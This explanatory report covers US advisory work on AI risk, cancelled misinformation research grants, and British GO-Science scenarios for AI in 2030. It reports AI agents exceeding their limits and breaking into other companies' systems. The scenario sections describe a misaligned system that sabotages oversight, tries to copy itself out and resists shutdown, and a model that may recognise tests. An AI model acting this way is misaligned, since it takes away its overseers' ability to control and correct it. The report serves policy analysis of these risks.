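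Developers have reason to keep some biological test results private, because the details could help an attacker. AISI withholds some of its methods for the same reason. The council would need access to these results to judge how serious the problem is, and would then have to leave much of what it learned out of a public report. It would also need intelligence about who wants to carry out a biological attack and how skilled they are, because an attack can remain unlikely if few people are trying, even when a model makes it easier.

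Model control is about whether people can keep an AI system within its instructions, and accountability is about who is responsible when they cannot. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, according to Stan. PCAST can draw on published research about monitoring AI agents and on incidents that companies have disclosed. These incidents show that agents can exceed their limits, but not how often they do. To estimate a rate, the council would need to know how many times companies ran their agents without trouble and how many failures they did not disclose. A company that looks hard for misbehaviour may disclose more of it than a careless rival, so a simple count of incidents could make the safer company look worse.

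Questions of accountability depend less on secret data, because laws and court judgments are public. Kupor has pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. PCAST could ask whether those laws work when a company's agent damages the computers of someone who never bought the product. But the question is partly legal and political, and scientists and executives have no special authority on such matters. The answer could also affect how much some members' own companies have to pay.

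Michael is developing a warning system for laboratories that could eventually give advisers much better data on failures of control. The council may have to finish its report before the system has collected much of it.

### Who sits on the council

The White House announced the 13 members on 25 March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found only one university scientist among them. The table groups them by their main connection with AI or business.

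| Connection | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies that develop AI models | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (formerly president of Alphabet, Google's parent company) |
| Chips, computers and computing services | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
| Venture capital | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Nuclear and fusion power | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
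| Other businesses | David Friedberg (formerly The Climate Corporation), Fred Ehrsam (a neurotechnology start-up) |
| University research | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, are the co-chairs. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead a risk study, presumably the PCAST report. If so, Sacks will lead the study for a task force he also takes part in. This could help the council's findings reach the right people, but it also makes them harder to treat as an outside check on the task force's views.

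Earlier councils also included people from industry, but in Trump's first term eight of the 15 members were university scientists, and only two of the seven from business were chief executives. The other five led research or technology at their companies. Taylor found a similar pattern under Presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. The present council is unusual in having so few academics and so many members who have run companies.

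This may change, since the White House said in March that it would soon appoint more members. When the administration relaunched PCAST, it promised to bring together leading people from academia, industry and government (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, 2025). Biosecurity is the most obvious gap for the new report, since none of the 13 members works mainly on dangerous diseases. A technical group could bring in specialists, however.

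### Conflicts of interest and the case for industry knowledge

The objection to the council's membership is that many of the advisers stand to gain or lose from their own advice. If the council recommended slower development, Nvidia might sell fewer chips and Oracle less computing time. Strict rules on model control would cost Meta and Google money. Even honest members could find a proposal unreasonable because they know what it would cost them.

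Some of these interests could favour strict rules, because large companies can sometimes afford requirements that would keep smaller competitors out of the market. Meta and Google might also benefit from a harsh assessment of OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no executives among the 13. The conflict of interest could therefore distort the report in several directions, which makes any bias harder for readers to correct.

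Defenders of the council can reply that companies now have much of the knowledge it needs. Outsiders rarely see how agents fail in a company's internal tests. People who run large AI operations also know which safeguards are practical. A committee without any of them might recommend controls that fail in use or address a problem developers have already solved.

This is a good argument for listening to industry, but a weaker one for the council's present membership. Chief executives usually depend on their research and security staff to know in detail how models fail, and earlier councils appointed such staff. Executives from Meta or Nvidia also cannot supply the internal records of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents carried out the break-ins that made control so urgent. The council can invite companies to give evidence, or recruit their engineers to a technical group, without letting their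 leaders decide the conclusions.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 partly addresses this problem by requiring a council's membership to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and the work it has to do. A group of technology executives might suit a report on how to build data centres faster, but it is a poor match for a report on holding technology companies to account. Adding consumer advocates, independent security researchers and specialists in law or public health would improve the balance. However, the requirement is vague, and courts have been reluctant to tell presidents whom to appoint.

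The rules on openness are more definite. Councils under the act must normally announce their meetings, let the public attend and make their minutes and papers available. They can close a session to discuss classified information or trade secrets. Much of the most useful evidence on AI risk is in those categories, so the public may see less of this study than of an ordinary PCAST report. Small working groups can also draft in private before the full council debates the text. Outsiders could hear the members' reasons at an open final meeting, but they might not learn which evidence the drafters left out.

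Disclosure also has limits. Outside members of federal advisory councils commonly serve as special government employees and report their finances to ethics officials in confidence. Members may have to stay out of matters that directly affect their own finances, unless officials grant a waiver. These restrictions are easier to apply to a contract for one company than to broad advice about an industry. Many of the PCAST members' relevant interests are obvious from their jobs, so readers would learn less from financial disclosures than from a public list of who drafted each part of the report and who withdrew from the discussion of liability.

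### The 2023 working group on generative AI

PCAST also worked on AI under President Biden. In May 2023 it set up a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other material. Two council members, the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene, led the group. It invited written comments from the public, including on how to detect and counter disinformation made with AI, which is not among the three areas in the 2026 commission.

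The council discussed AI at a public meeting that month, in San Diego and online. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) list participants including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; the economists Daron Acemoglu and Sendhil Mullainathan; and Sarah Kreps, who studies government and technology. Hassabis could describe frontier research from inside a company, while the council's members remained responsible for the advice.

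The main result was *Supercharging Research*, an April 2024 report on using AI to meet global challenges. It emphasized what AI could do for science but also stressed the need for trustworthy systems, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the council livestreamed the session at which members considered the report for approval. This process is a useful precedent for gathering evidence and adopting a report in public, but a limited one for the 2026 study, which deals with danger and responsibility and needs far more confidential information.

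The earlier work also took about 11 months. Biden signed his executive order on AI safety in October 2023, roughly halfway through, so the council's report came too late to shape it. In 2026 PCAST has less than four months to reach the Force before its deadline.

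## The United States: from funding research on misinformation to dropping the term

In December 2022 the White House published a plan for research on false and misleading information. By the summer of 2025 the government had cancelled many of the grants in that field and told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. The science offices involved were badly placed to resist these changes after a new President took office in January 2025. The National Science and Technology Council, which wrote the 2022 plan, exists partly to keep federal science programmes consistent with the President's goals.

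### The 2022 research roadmap

The plan was the National Science and Technology Council's *Roadmap for Researchers on Priorities Related to Information Integrity Research and Development* (2022). Officials from many agencies, led by OSTP, worked on it for a year. They consulted universities, companies, charities, the FBI and the CIA. Bernard (2023) points out in *Inside the White House Roadmap for Information Integrity Research* that the White House put it online on 30 December, just before a holiday weekend.

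The officials found no existing word for information that may cause harm regardless of the intent of the person spreading it, so they settled on "corrupted information". The term covers inaccurate, misleading or deceptive material, as well as material that someone has artificially amplified. A true story could therefore count if thousands of fake accounts made it look more popular than it was. "Manipulated information" is corrupted information that someone produces or alters to deceive, mislead or attack for some kind of gain. High-integrity information, by contrast, separates fact from opinion, makes uncertainty clear and can be traced to its source.

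The council also defined three older terms. Its definitions of misinformation and disinformation are close to the usual ones, and it defined malinformation as accurate information that someone spreads or slants to cause harm. The council did not build its plan around malinformation, but the term later helped the plan's opponents because officials could use it to treat true statements as threats.

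The council's research priorities included better models of how information spreads and how design choices, such as limits on resharing a post, affect that spread. It also wanted to know which skills and warnings help people judge what they see, and whether technology that records where an image came from could make online channels more trustworthy. Another priority was organised campaigns of deception, which are cheap to run and expensive to counter. The council expected deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people, to make these campaigns even cheaper. Its examples were forged government identity documents and foreign agents posing as Americans. The remaining priorities were to give researchers access to companies' data and to get their results to people who could use them.

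Much of this concerned fraud rather than politics. According to the council, older Americans lost $184 million to fraud in 2018, and veterans and retired military personnel reported $66 million in fraud in 2020.

The council knew the subject was sensitive and included several safeguards for free speech. It recommended no laws or regulations and took no position on policy. Research had to respect the First Amendment and leave people free to reach their own conclusions. Private companies would keep the final say over content on their platforms, within the law. The council conceded that efforts by companies and parts of government to provide reliable information had sometimes made misconceptions worse or raised concerns about free speech.

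These limits on the research were sensible, but they could not control how others used the results. For example, the council called for early warning of harmful campaigns. A health department could use such a system to answer a rumour about a vaccine, but another official could use it to find critics and press a company to remove their posts.

### The censorship order and the cancelled grants

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order titled *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he accused the Biden administration of coercing social media companies into suppressing speech "under the guise of combatting" misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. He barred federal employees from any conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge an American citizen's free speech, and barred agencies from spending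 money on such conduct. He also told the Attorney General to investigate the government's activities over the previous four years.

The order does not mention research grants, and its main prohibition covers only conduct that the Constitution already forbids. The National Science Foundation (NSF) went further in April. According to NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025), the agency will not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation if that research "could be used to infringe" on Americans' speech rights in a way that advances a preferred narrative. This test is much looser because it requires showing only that someone could misuse a study, not that the study has violated anyone's rights. Almost any finding about persuasion could be misused in this way.

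NSF began cancelling grants the same month. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body, had arrived at the agency on 14 April. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) cites several people with knowledge of NSF who described these officials as the driving force behind the cancellations. NSF normally ends a grant early only after a review finds that the researcher has broken the grant's terms, and the researcher can appeal. This time it refused to hear appeals, reasoning that the researchers had nothing to dispute because it was not accusing them of any fault.

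Published totals for the cuts differ widely, mainly because they cover different subjects and dates. Most of the cancelled grants concerned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) rather than misinformation. The best figures for misinformation alone come from Indicator, a publication about online deception, which searched NSF's database for grants at risk and wrote to the researchers leading them. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025), a New York Times article, gives the largest total.

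| Who counted, and when | What the figure covers | Grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE, April 2025 | Cancelled grants on all subjects | 402 | $233 million in claimed savings |
| Nextgov/FCW, April 2025 | Cancelled grants on all subjects | About 430 | About $328 million |
| Myers, mid-May 2025 | Cancelled grants on all subjects | More than 1,400 | More than $1 billion |
| Indicator, April 2025 | Misinformation grants confirmed as cancelled | At least 25 | $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent |
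| Indicator, April 2025 | Misinformation grants possibly affected | 136 | $93.9 million |

Only 28 of the researchers replied to Indicator, and most of those had lost their grants. Indicator therefore guessed that the true loss was four or five times what it could confirm, or roughly $30 million in unspent money. That guess could be too high, because people who had just lost a grant had more reason to reply. The confirmed figure is a minimum, though, since NSF kept announcing cancellations every Friday until at least mid-May. A loss of $30 million would be well under 1 per cent of NSF's $8.5 billion annual budget, but it would be serious for a small field, especially for doctoral students whose pay comes from such grants.

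Some of the cancelled projects were directly relevant to AI. The Rochester Institute of Technology was designing a tool to detect AI-generated photographs and videos, and another researcher was working on ways to prove where images came from. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, was studying how repetition makes people more likely to believe a lie. Other cancellations are hard to explain even by the administration's own reasoning. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer in Colorado, lost a grant to research ways around internet censorship in China. He suspected that someone had seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it.

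The cuts extended beyond NSF. Myers reports that the National Institutes of Health ended at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including some on how they undermine cancer treatment. The Pentagon cut a social science programme that had paid for a study of Russian propaganda before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The FBI closed its unit on foreign influence operations.

### What the courts have decided

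Some researchers recovered their funding for a time. In June 2025, in *Thakur v. Trump*, a federal court in California ordered NSF to restore grants led by University of California researchers that NSF had cancelled by form letter. NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions. The order applied to grants on any subject, so it could help misinformation researchers.

In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed the protection for researchers. It ruled that those who complained only about the unexplained form letters should probably have gone to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government money. It kept the protection for researchers who had lost grants under Trump's separate orders against DEI, because the government had probably punished them for a viewpoint. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects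 case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. This does not settle the law for the whole country, because a court in another region has lifted an injunction against the same DEI orders, as The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains.

Misinformation researchers could try the same constitutional argument, but it fits their case less well. Misinformation is a subject rather than an opinion, so the government could say that it has only stopped funding research on that subject. But NSF's statement makes this defence harder, because objecting to research that advances "a preferred narrative" sounds like objecting to a viewpoint.

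### The AI risk framework

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended the reversal to guidance on AI by telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its main guide for organisations that build or use AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The voluntary framework sets out how an organisation can assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and deal with them. NIST wrote it over 18 months with help from more than 240 organisations.

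NIST had not finished the revision by late August 2026, 13 months after the instruction. It still listed a new version of its *AI Risk Management Framework* as "in progress" on the framework's web page, and the 2023 text remained online. The instruction has therefore had less visible effect than the grant cancellations, which took a few weeks.

Removing the references would not stop a company from checking whether its products mislead people. The framework's criteria also include validity and reliability, so a chatbot that invents medical advice would still fall short. Deliberate deception is harder to catch because a program that makes a convincing fake video of a mayor at a user's request is working as the user wanted, and the harm falls on people who never used it. A company that tests only whether its product works could miss this harm without a reminder to consider misinformation. NIST's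 2024 report on synthetic content covers such fakes, but a company would have to know to look for it.

### Is research on misinformation a form of censorship?

The case for the reversal is that officials should not judge what is true, because they can be mistaken and often have an interest in the answer. Officials who keep a list of false claims will be tempted to add claims that embarrass them. They may not need to ban anything, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill can treat an official's suggestion as an order.

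Supporters of the cuts can point to projects that went beyond observation. *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), published by the conservative outlet The Federalist, reports that an NSF programme on trust and authenticity in communication, started in 2021, gave out $39 million, including $5 million to each of six teams. It says that recipients built software to control speech labelled as misinformation about subjects such as Covid-19 treatments and election integrity. "Censorship tools" is the outlet's description, and a tool that shows readers more context is very different from one that deletes posts. But concern about censorship is reasonable when a tool singles out disputed political or medical claims, particularly early in an epidemic, when experts may still change their minds. The concern is most serious when agencies with power over a company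 also give it the tool's findings.

The argument is a weak reason to end a whole field of research. Myers reports that there is no evidence that any of the cancelled studies led to the censorship of conservatives, and that none of the grant summaries the newspaper reviewed called for censoring content. Social media companies decided which posts to remove and which accounts to suspend. Some of the research may even have led them to remove less. Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts, cites several misinformation scholars who have received NSF grants. Indicator found that the cuts had affected at least one of them.

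The case against the reversal is that measuring how falsehoods spread does not silence anybody. This argument is strongest for forgeries, because whether a video came from a camera or an AI model does not depend on which party it helps. Measurement can also support people who think the danger is exaggerated. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that manipulation with AI is not yet widespread, and nobody could reach or check that conclusion without counting cases.

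The defence is less convincing for research on disputed claims. To measure how far false statements about vaccines or elections spread, a researcher first has to decide which statements are false. If most researchers in a field share a political outlook, they may study one side's errors more than the other's, and peer review does not correct this if the reviewers share that outlook too. Many projects also aimed to change what people believe. One of the cancelled grants was for using AI to "detect and mitigate" false health information. Matthew Motta, a researcher on science communication quoted by Moynihan in *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*, says the purpose is to give people information so they can make decisions that reflect the best available science. He adds that researchers do not claim to be the only judges of scientific fact. His aim is respectable,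 but it involves persuasion as well as measurement, and people who distrust the government may reasonably ask why it should fund such work.

In their Supreme Court appeal over the DEI grants, the administration's lawyers made another argument that bears on this dispute. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, argues that a government may consider viewpoints when it chooses which research to fund. It argues that a researcher who loses a grant can still say the same things at her own expense, so the government has not suppressed her speech. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that favouring and disfavouring points of view is "the very business of government".

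If that is right, it also weakens the complaint about the earlier grants. Funding a study of online falsehoods doesn't stop anyone from speaking, just as ending the funding doesn't stop the researcher. The complaint holds only where someone used the research to get speech removed. A policy aimed at that problem could have stopped agencies from passing lists of claims to social media companies and ended support for tools that select political opinions for removal, while leaving research on detecting forgeries alone. NSF instead cancelled grants by subject, and perhaps by keyword. One cancelled grant was for educational material about AI and had the word "misinformation" in its summary.

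### Official statements about AI warnings

Members of the administration have been more willing to judge claims about AI risk. For example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called warnings about existential risk alarmist, and Trump called warnings about AI a hoax. Since a hoax is a deliberate deception, Trump is in effect accusing people of spreading disinformation, although his administration avoids the word. These statements are not censorship, because they don't require anyone to withdraw a warning.

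Tests and incident records can settle parts of this disagreement, such as whether AI agents break out of their limits, how often they do so and whether a particular safeguard stops them. An official can accept that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems and still doubt that AI threatens human survival, because a break-in shows that control failed once but is much weaker evidence about whether a failure could become irreversible. To argue about irreversible failure, both sides would have to say what they expect to happen, how likely they think it is and what would change their minds.

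Other parts are about tone. Calling a warning "alarmist" can mean that the danger is smaller than the speaker claims, which is a matter of evidence, or that the speaker describes it in a needlessly frightening way. People sometimes describe a real danger in lurid terms or make a false claim calmly. Experiments can measure how a warning's wording affects those who hear it, but not whether the warning is correct. Bessent's use of the word leaves it unclear which complaint he is making, so it is hard to answer him.

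Trump's renaming of AI as "super intelligence" mainly changes the language, but it also has some effect on the evidence. The new name makes ordinary software sound more powerful than it is, which is hard to reconcile with complaints that other people exaggerate what AI can do. Surveys about "super intelligence" also cannot safely be compared with older surveys about AI, because some people will think of a chatbot and others of a machine that outwits everyone. Dropping "misinformation" similarly makes it harder to trace federal research on forged videos, because anyone looking for it now has to guess which other words officials have used.

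The public is more worried than the administration's language suggests. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, three-quarters of Americans said that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll measures opinion and doesn't show how large the risk is. Some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or lost jobs rather than loss of control, and some may consider the danger modest but still want companies to do more about it. Still, the result suggests that calling the warnings a hoax has not persuaded most people. Good test results might do more to reassure them, if the federal testing centre resumed publishing its reports.

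## Britain: the government's scenarios for AI in 2030

GO-Science, the British government's science office, approaches disputed warnings about AI by asking what the government would need to do if they came true. It has written two sets of five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. Each scenario is an internally consistent account of a possible future, not a forecast. GO-Science encourages departments to stress-test their plans by checking how they would perform in several scenarios. This can expose weaknesses that officials would otherwise discover in a crisis. It doesn't show which future is most likely, so officials still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

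### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) began the first set of scenarios in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That October it published a companion paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, on what the most capable general-purpose systems could do and the dangers they might bring. It did not publish the scenarios until 2025, in *AI 2030 Scenarios*. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the work.

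GO-Science started with 27 open questions, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves and whether the supply of chips would hold up. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter greatly to AI's future and that nobody can yet settle. These were AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how much people use it and how well countries cooperate. For each one, GO-Science described two extremes that seemed plausible for 2030. The extremes for access were that large technology companies control the leading models, or that start-ups and open-source developers can run powerful models of their own.

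Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 possible scenarios, too many for a busy official to use. GO-Science therefore compared each outcome with the outcomes of the other four uncertainties, looking for pairs of outcomes that could hardly occur together. This took 40 comparisons, because five uncertainties can be paired in ten ways and each pairing has four combinations of outcomes. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight scenarios, because the other three uncertainties can still combine in eight ways.

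The pairing of open access with high safety illustrates the reasoning. According to GO-Science, the experts thought open access fitted best with less safe systems, because bad actors can misuse an open model more easily and authorities find it harder to monitor. They associated safer systems with closer international cooperation, but thought countries would struggle to cooperate if nobody controlled access. A world in which anyone can modify the most powerful models and those models are still reliably safe therefore needs some special explanation. Rejecting that pair would leave 24 combinations, and none of the final five scenarios includes the pair.

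These checks cut the 32 combinations to 13. The experts then voted, and GO-Science used their votes to pick five scenarios for their variety and interest rather than for their likelihood. Finally, it wrote a story for each scenario, replaced the either-or outcomes with scores from 1 to 5, and commissioned a small exercise to hear what members of the public thought.

The process left plenty of room for judgement. The experts thought that very capable AI fitted best with controlled access, yet one of the final scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, combines it with open access. In that scenario, open-source developers join several narrow systems together to make powerful autonomous agents, and the large companies take weeks to catch up. Whether a future was judged "incoherent" therefore depended partly on whether the people in the workshop could think of a plausible story for it.

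The other four scenarios were AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which automation causes a public backlash; AI "Wild West", in which criminals and hostile states exploit a crowded market; Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, in which a company releases a system so general that nobody can test it fully; and AI Disappoints. GO-Science listed more extreme events separately as "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it outperforms all humans at every cognitive task.

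### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, on 15 June 2026. The project team came from GO-Science, AISI and DSIT, then the science department. Officials from 13 departments and other government bodies took part in workshops, and outside reviewers included people from AI companies, universities and long-term safety organisations.

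The team rewrote all the evidence behind the scenarios, using published research, the workshops and peer review. Since 2023, AI systems had developed from chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks with little help. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had come within about three months of the best closed models, whose developers keep the inner workings private. The first set of scenarios had relied on the expectation that leading companies would stay well ahead of open developers for at least a few years, although it included some in which they did not.

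GO-Science kept the original five uncertainties with some changes and added a sixth, labour displacement, after reviewers objected to including jobs under AI use. Companies can use AI heavily without putting many people out of work. In one new scenario, they adopt it widely but mostly to help their staff produce more, while in another they use it to replace staff. A single score for adoption would have hidden much of the difference between these scenarios.

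Each uncertainty now has a five-point scale, with 1 and 5 marking the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible by 2030. For example, a 1 for capability still means systems much better than today's, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. Six five-point scales give 15,625 combinations, so GO-Science used research and expert judgement to choose a few coherent ones. It also kept many themes from the earlier scenarios.

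GO-Science renamed its "safety" scale "security", saying the new name reflected the subject more clearly. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute in the same way. But the contents of the scale also changed. In 2023 GO-Science counted a system as safe if it followed widely accepted social values, and the assessment included bias. The new scale measures whether systems act as intended and stay under human control. It also covers malicious use, which GO-Science had previously placed under the use of AI.

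The security score combines control over models with malicious use, which creates the same problem that GO-Science solved by separating jobs from adoption. The score falls both when a criminal uses a model to attack a bank and when a model doesn't follow its operators' instructions, but the two call for different responses. Better control over models would do little to stop the criminal, whose model already follows instructions. Departments using the scenarios therefore need to read the stories as well as the scores.

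### Five possible futures

The table gives GO-Science's scores for the four uncertainties most relevant to AI risk. Higher scores are not always better, since a 5 for jobs means AI has displaced the most workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Jobs displaced | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1: AI automates many digital tasks but is weaker than people at open-ended work | 4: defences generally keep pace with attacks | 1: losses mainly affect junior and routine jobs | 3: competition continues without major escalation |
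| Open Frontier | 1: much the same as in Slow Burn | 2: attackers outpace defenders and some systems escape control | 3: the most exposed industries make large lay-offs | 2: the world splits into American and Chinese spheres |
| Augmented Growth | 3: AI can do most tasks of a remote worker | 5: systems generally act as intended and defences stop most large attacks | 2: many jobs change but unemployment is stable | 5: allies share safety standards, with partial compliance |
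| Transformation Economy | 3: much the same as in Augmented Growth | 4: systems generally obey, but serious misuse continues | 4: unemployment reaches recession levels | 1: Britain depends on foreign technology and has little influence |
| Take-Off | 5: AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks | 1: the leading system secretly resists human control | 5: unemployment exceeds recession levels | 1: an arms race is as tense as the Cold War |

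In the first two scenarios, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, computing power and good data are scarce, and companies adopt AI about as gradually as factories adopted electricity. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses turn to cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese. More countries and companies can then compete, but more criminals can use the models too. The two scenarios have similar technology but very different levels of danger, so capability is not the only thing that matters.

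The next two scenarios also share a level of AI capability. In Augmented Growth, laws, public expectations and limited computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and wages rise with productivity. In Transformation Economy, companies automate whole jobs from 2029, and only half of the people they replace find new work. The lost wages reduce spending enough to cancel out almost all of the expected growth, and most of the profits go abroad.

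In Take-Off, AI systems do much of the research needed to build better AI systems, so progress accelerates. GO-Science treated runaway self-improvement as a wildcard in 2023. By 2026 it had included something very similar in one of its five main scenarios, though it still gave no estimate of how likely this was.

### Loss of control and "existential harms"

In the Take-Off scenario, the leading AI system has acquired goals during training that its developers did not intend and have not noticed. It sabotages work that might limit its independence, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Each incident looks like an isolated fault, and the repairs seem to work. American leaders dismiss the warnings because they fear losing the race with China, and they have already given the system control over critical services.

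GO-Science tells its readers that this system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators do not share, but officials living through these events would not know that. The earlier scenario, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, was more realistic in this respect, because its evaluators could not tell whether the system was behaving well or had recognised a test. GO-Science gave that system a safety score of 4, then in 2026 merged the scenario with Unpredictable Advanced AI and lowered the score to 1. The merged scenario makes the danger easier to understand, but a department would probably learn more from an exercise in which participants saw only the leaked memo and the apparently successful repairs.

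Loss of control also happens in Open Frontier, which has a low score for capability. Operators occasionally lose control of systems through misalignment, sabotage or a chain of failures among several agents. Some of these systems run vast numbers of copies of themselves, collect resources and avoid being shut down. A department that prepared for loss of control only if progress accelerated would miss this possibility. By September 2026, three months after GO-Science published the scenarios, the Associated Press was describing real systems that had eluded their makers' control.

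GO-Science's evidence review describes three ways people could completely lose control of AI. They could hand over more and more decisions until they had little influence left. A misaligned system could cause harm deliberately, through cyberattacks or by persuading powerful people. Or a system could malfunction while running essential infrastructure. GO-Science found no known method that reliably aligns AI systems with their operators' intentions. It cites an estimate that investment in AI capabilities may be more than 100 times the investment in alignment research. Monitoring and human approval might be enough, but careless or malicious operators may not use them. These checks also slow a system down, which gives even responsible companies a reason to cut them back.

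One of GO-Science's main findings is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". This is stronger than the language in its first report, which noted that many experts considered existential risks very unlikely, with few plausible routes to them. The most direct support for the new wording is the Take-Off scenario's outlook to 2040, in which a misaligned system takes extreme measures to keep or increase its power. GO-Science describes how such a disaster might happen without showing that it is likely.

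The phrase "without government intervention" also needs care, because GO-Science deliberately left British policy out of the scenarios, so they cannot show that intervention would prevent the harm. In Take-Off, the American government is deeply involved in the leading AI project and controls access to its systems, and rivalry between governments is one reason people ignore the warnings. The scenario is a better argument for specific interventions, such as an agreement to slow the race or independent checks on the leading system, than for government involvement in general. Britain could not bring about either of these interventions on its own.

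### A hospital cyber defence plan in all five futures

A hypothetical plan shows what stress-testing can reveal. Suppose the health service wants to use an AI system from one American company to protect hospitals from cyberattacks. The system searches hospital software for flaws and writes fixes, and a security specialist approves each fix before it takes effect. In case an attack succeeds anyway, the plan requires every hospital to be able to work on paper for 24 hours.

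In the Slow Burn scenario, the plan mostly works, because AI helps defenders find and fix flaws at least as fast as attackers can exploit them. The main danger is that the health service's supplier could go out of business, as many start-ups do when the value of AI companies falls in 2028. The health service should therefore find out whether its supplier could survive such a fall. Many people also oppose the use of AI in healthcare, so hospitals may have to explain that a security tool does not make medical decisions.

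In the Open Frontier scenario, criminals and hostile states can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run automated attacks that last for weeks. The slowest part of the plan is the specialist who approves repairs one at a time. That specialist would fall behind, and 24 hours of working on paper would be far too short. But defenders can use cheap open-weight models too. Hospitals could run a second scanner on their own computers and rely less on the American company.

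In Augmented Growth, attacks succeed less often, but hospitals depend on AI for much more of their work. Computing power is scarce, so the security system might have to compete with diagnostic tools for it. GO-Science expects many workers in this scenario to struggle when AI systems fail. A written instruction to go back to paper would do little to help nurses and doctors who had never practised working that way.

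In the Transformation Economy scenario, the health service would have trouble with the supplier because two American companies provide the leading systems, and a country's access to them may depend on its political relations with the United States. The health service would also find it harder to recruit security specialists, since employers in many fields have almost stopped hiring beginners. Falling tax revenue and rising welfare costs would put pressure on the plan's budget.

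In Take-Off, the plan's basic assumption could be wrong, because a misaligned system may be the greatest threat to the hospitals it is supposed to protect. The specialist still approves each repair but no longer understands the code well enough to notice a hidden way into the network. Hospitals would need to be able to disconnect the system quickly and check its work with tools that do not depend on it.

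The plan could include regular practice at working without computers for more than a day, which would help in all five futures, and a second supplier, which would help in most. Deciding how to approve repairs is harder. Automatic repairs make more sense in Open Frontier, because the attackers are fast, but Take-Off calls for more human checks, because the repairs themselves may be dangerous. The health service could automate only repairs that staff can easily reverse, on computers that do not run medical equipment, but this would still be too slow for Open Frontier and too risky for Take-Off. Officials need some idea of which future is more likely before they can choose a balance.

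### Why there are no probabilities

GO-Science does not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data or calculations cannot resolve deep uncertainty. It also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so a probability for each one would be hard to interpret. If GO-Science called one future the most likely, some departments would probably plan only for that one.

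These are good reasons to avoid precise figures, but weaker reasons to avoid any judgement at all, because a department with a limited budget has to weigh the scenarios against each other anyway. Without guidance from GO-Science, each department will make its own guess, and may not write it down. This works against GO-Science's aim of giving the whole government a shared basis for planning.

GO-Science also makes judgements about likelihood elsewhere in the document. It expects a few large companies to continue dominating frontier AI until 2030, which counts against Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete. Angela McLean, who heads GO-Science, writes in her foreword that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with Slow Burn, in which AI adds very little to economic growth. GO-Science could have asked the experts at its workshops for rough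 ranges of likelihood and published their reasons and disagreements. That would have given officials estimates to challenge, without implying that the likelihoods can be calculated.

A department can partly make up for the gap by deciding in advance which events would change its plans. GO-Science suggests that officials ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. For the hospital plan, the health service might track how long attackers take to exploit newly discovered flaws. If that time kept falling, the service would have a reason to automate more repairs, even if no one had yet agreed on how likely Open Frontier was.

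### Why British policy is missing

Both sets of scenarios leave out any action the British government might take, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. In the first set, GO-Science also left out futures that were mostly favourable, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action. All five scenarios in that set therefore had serious problems. Adding Augmented Growth in 2026 made the set more balanced.

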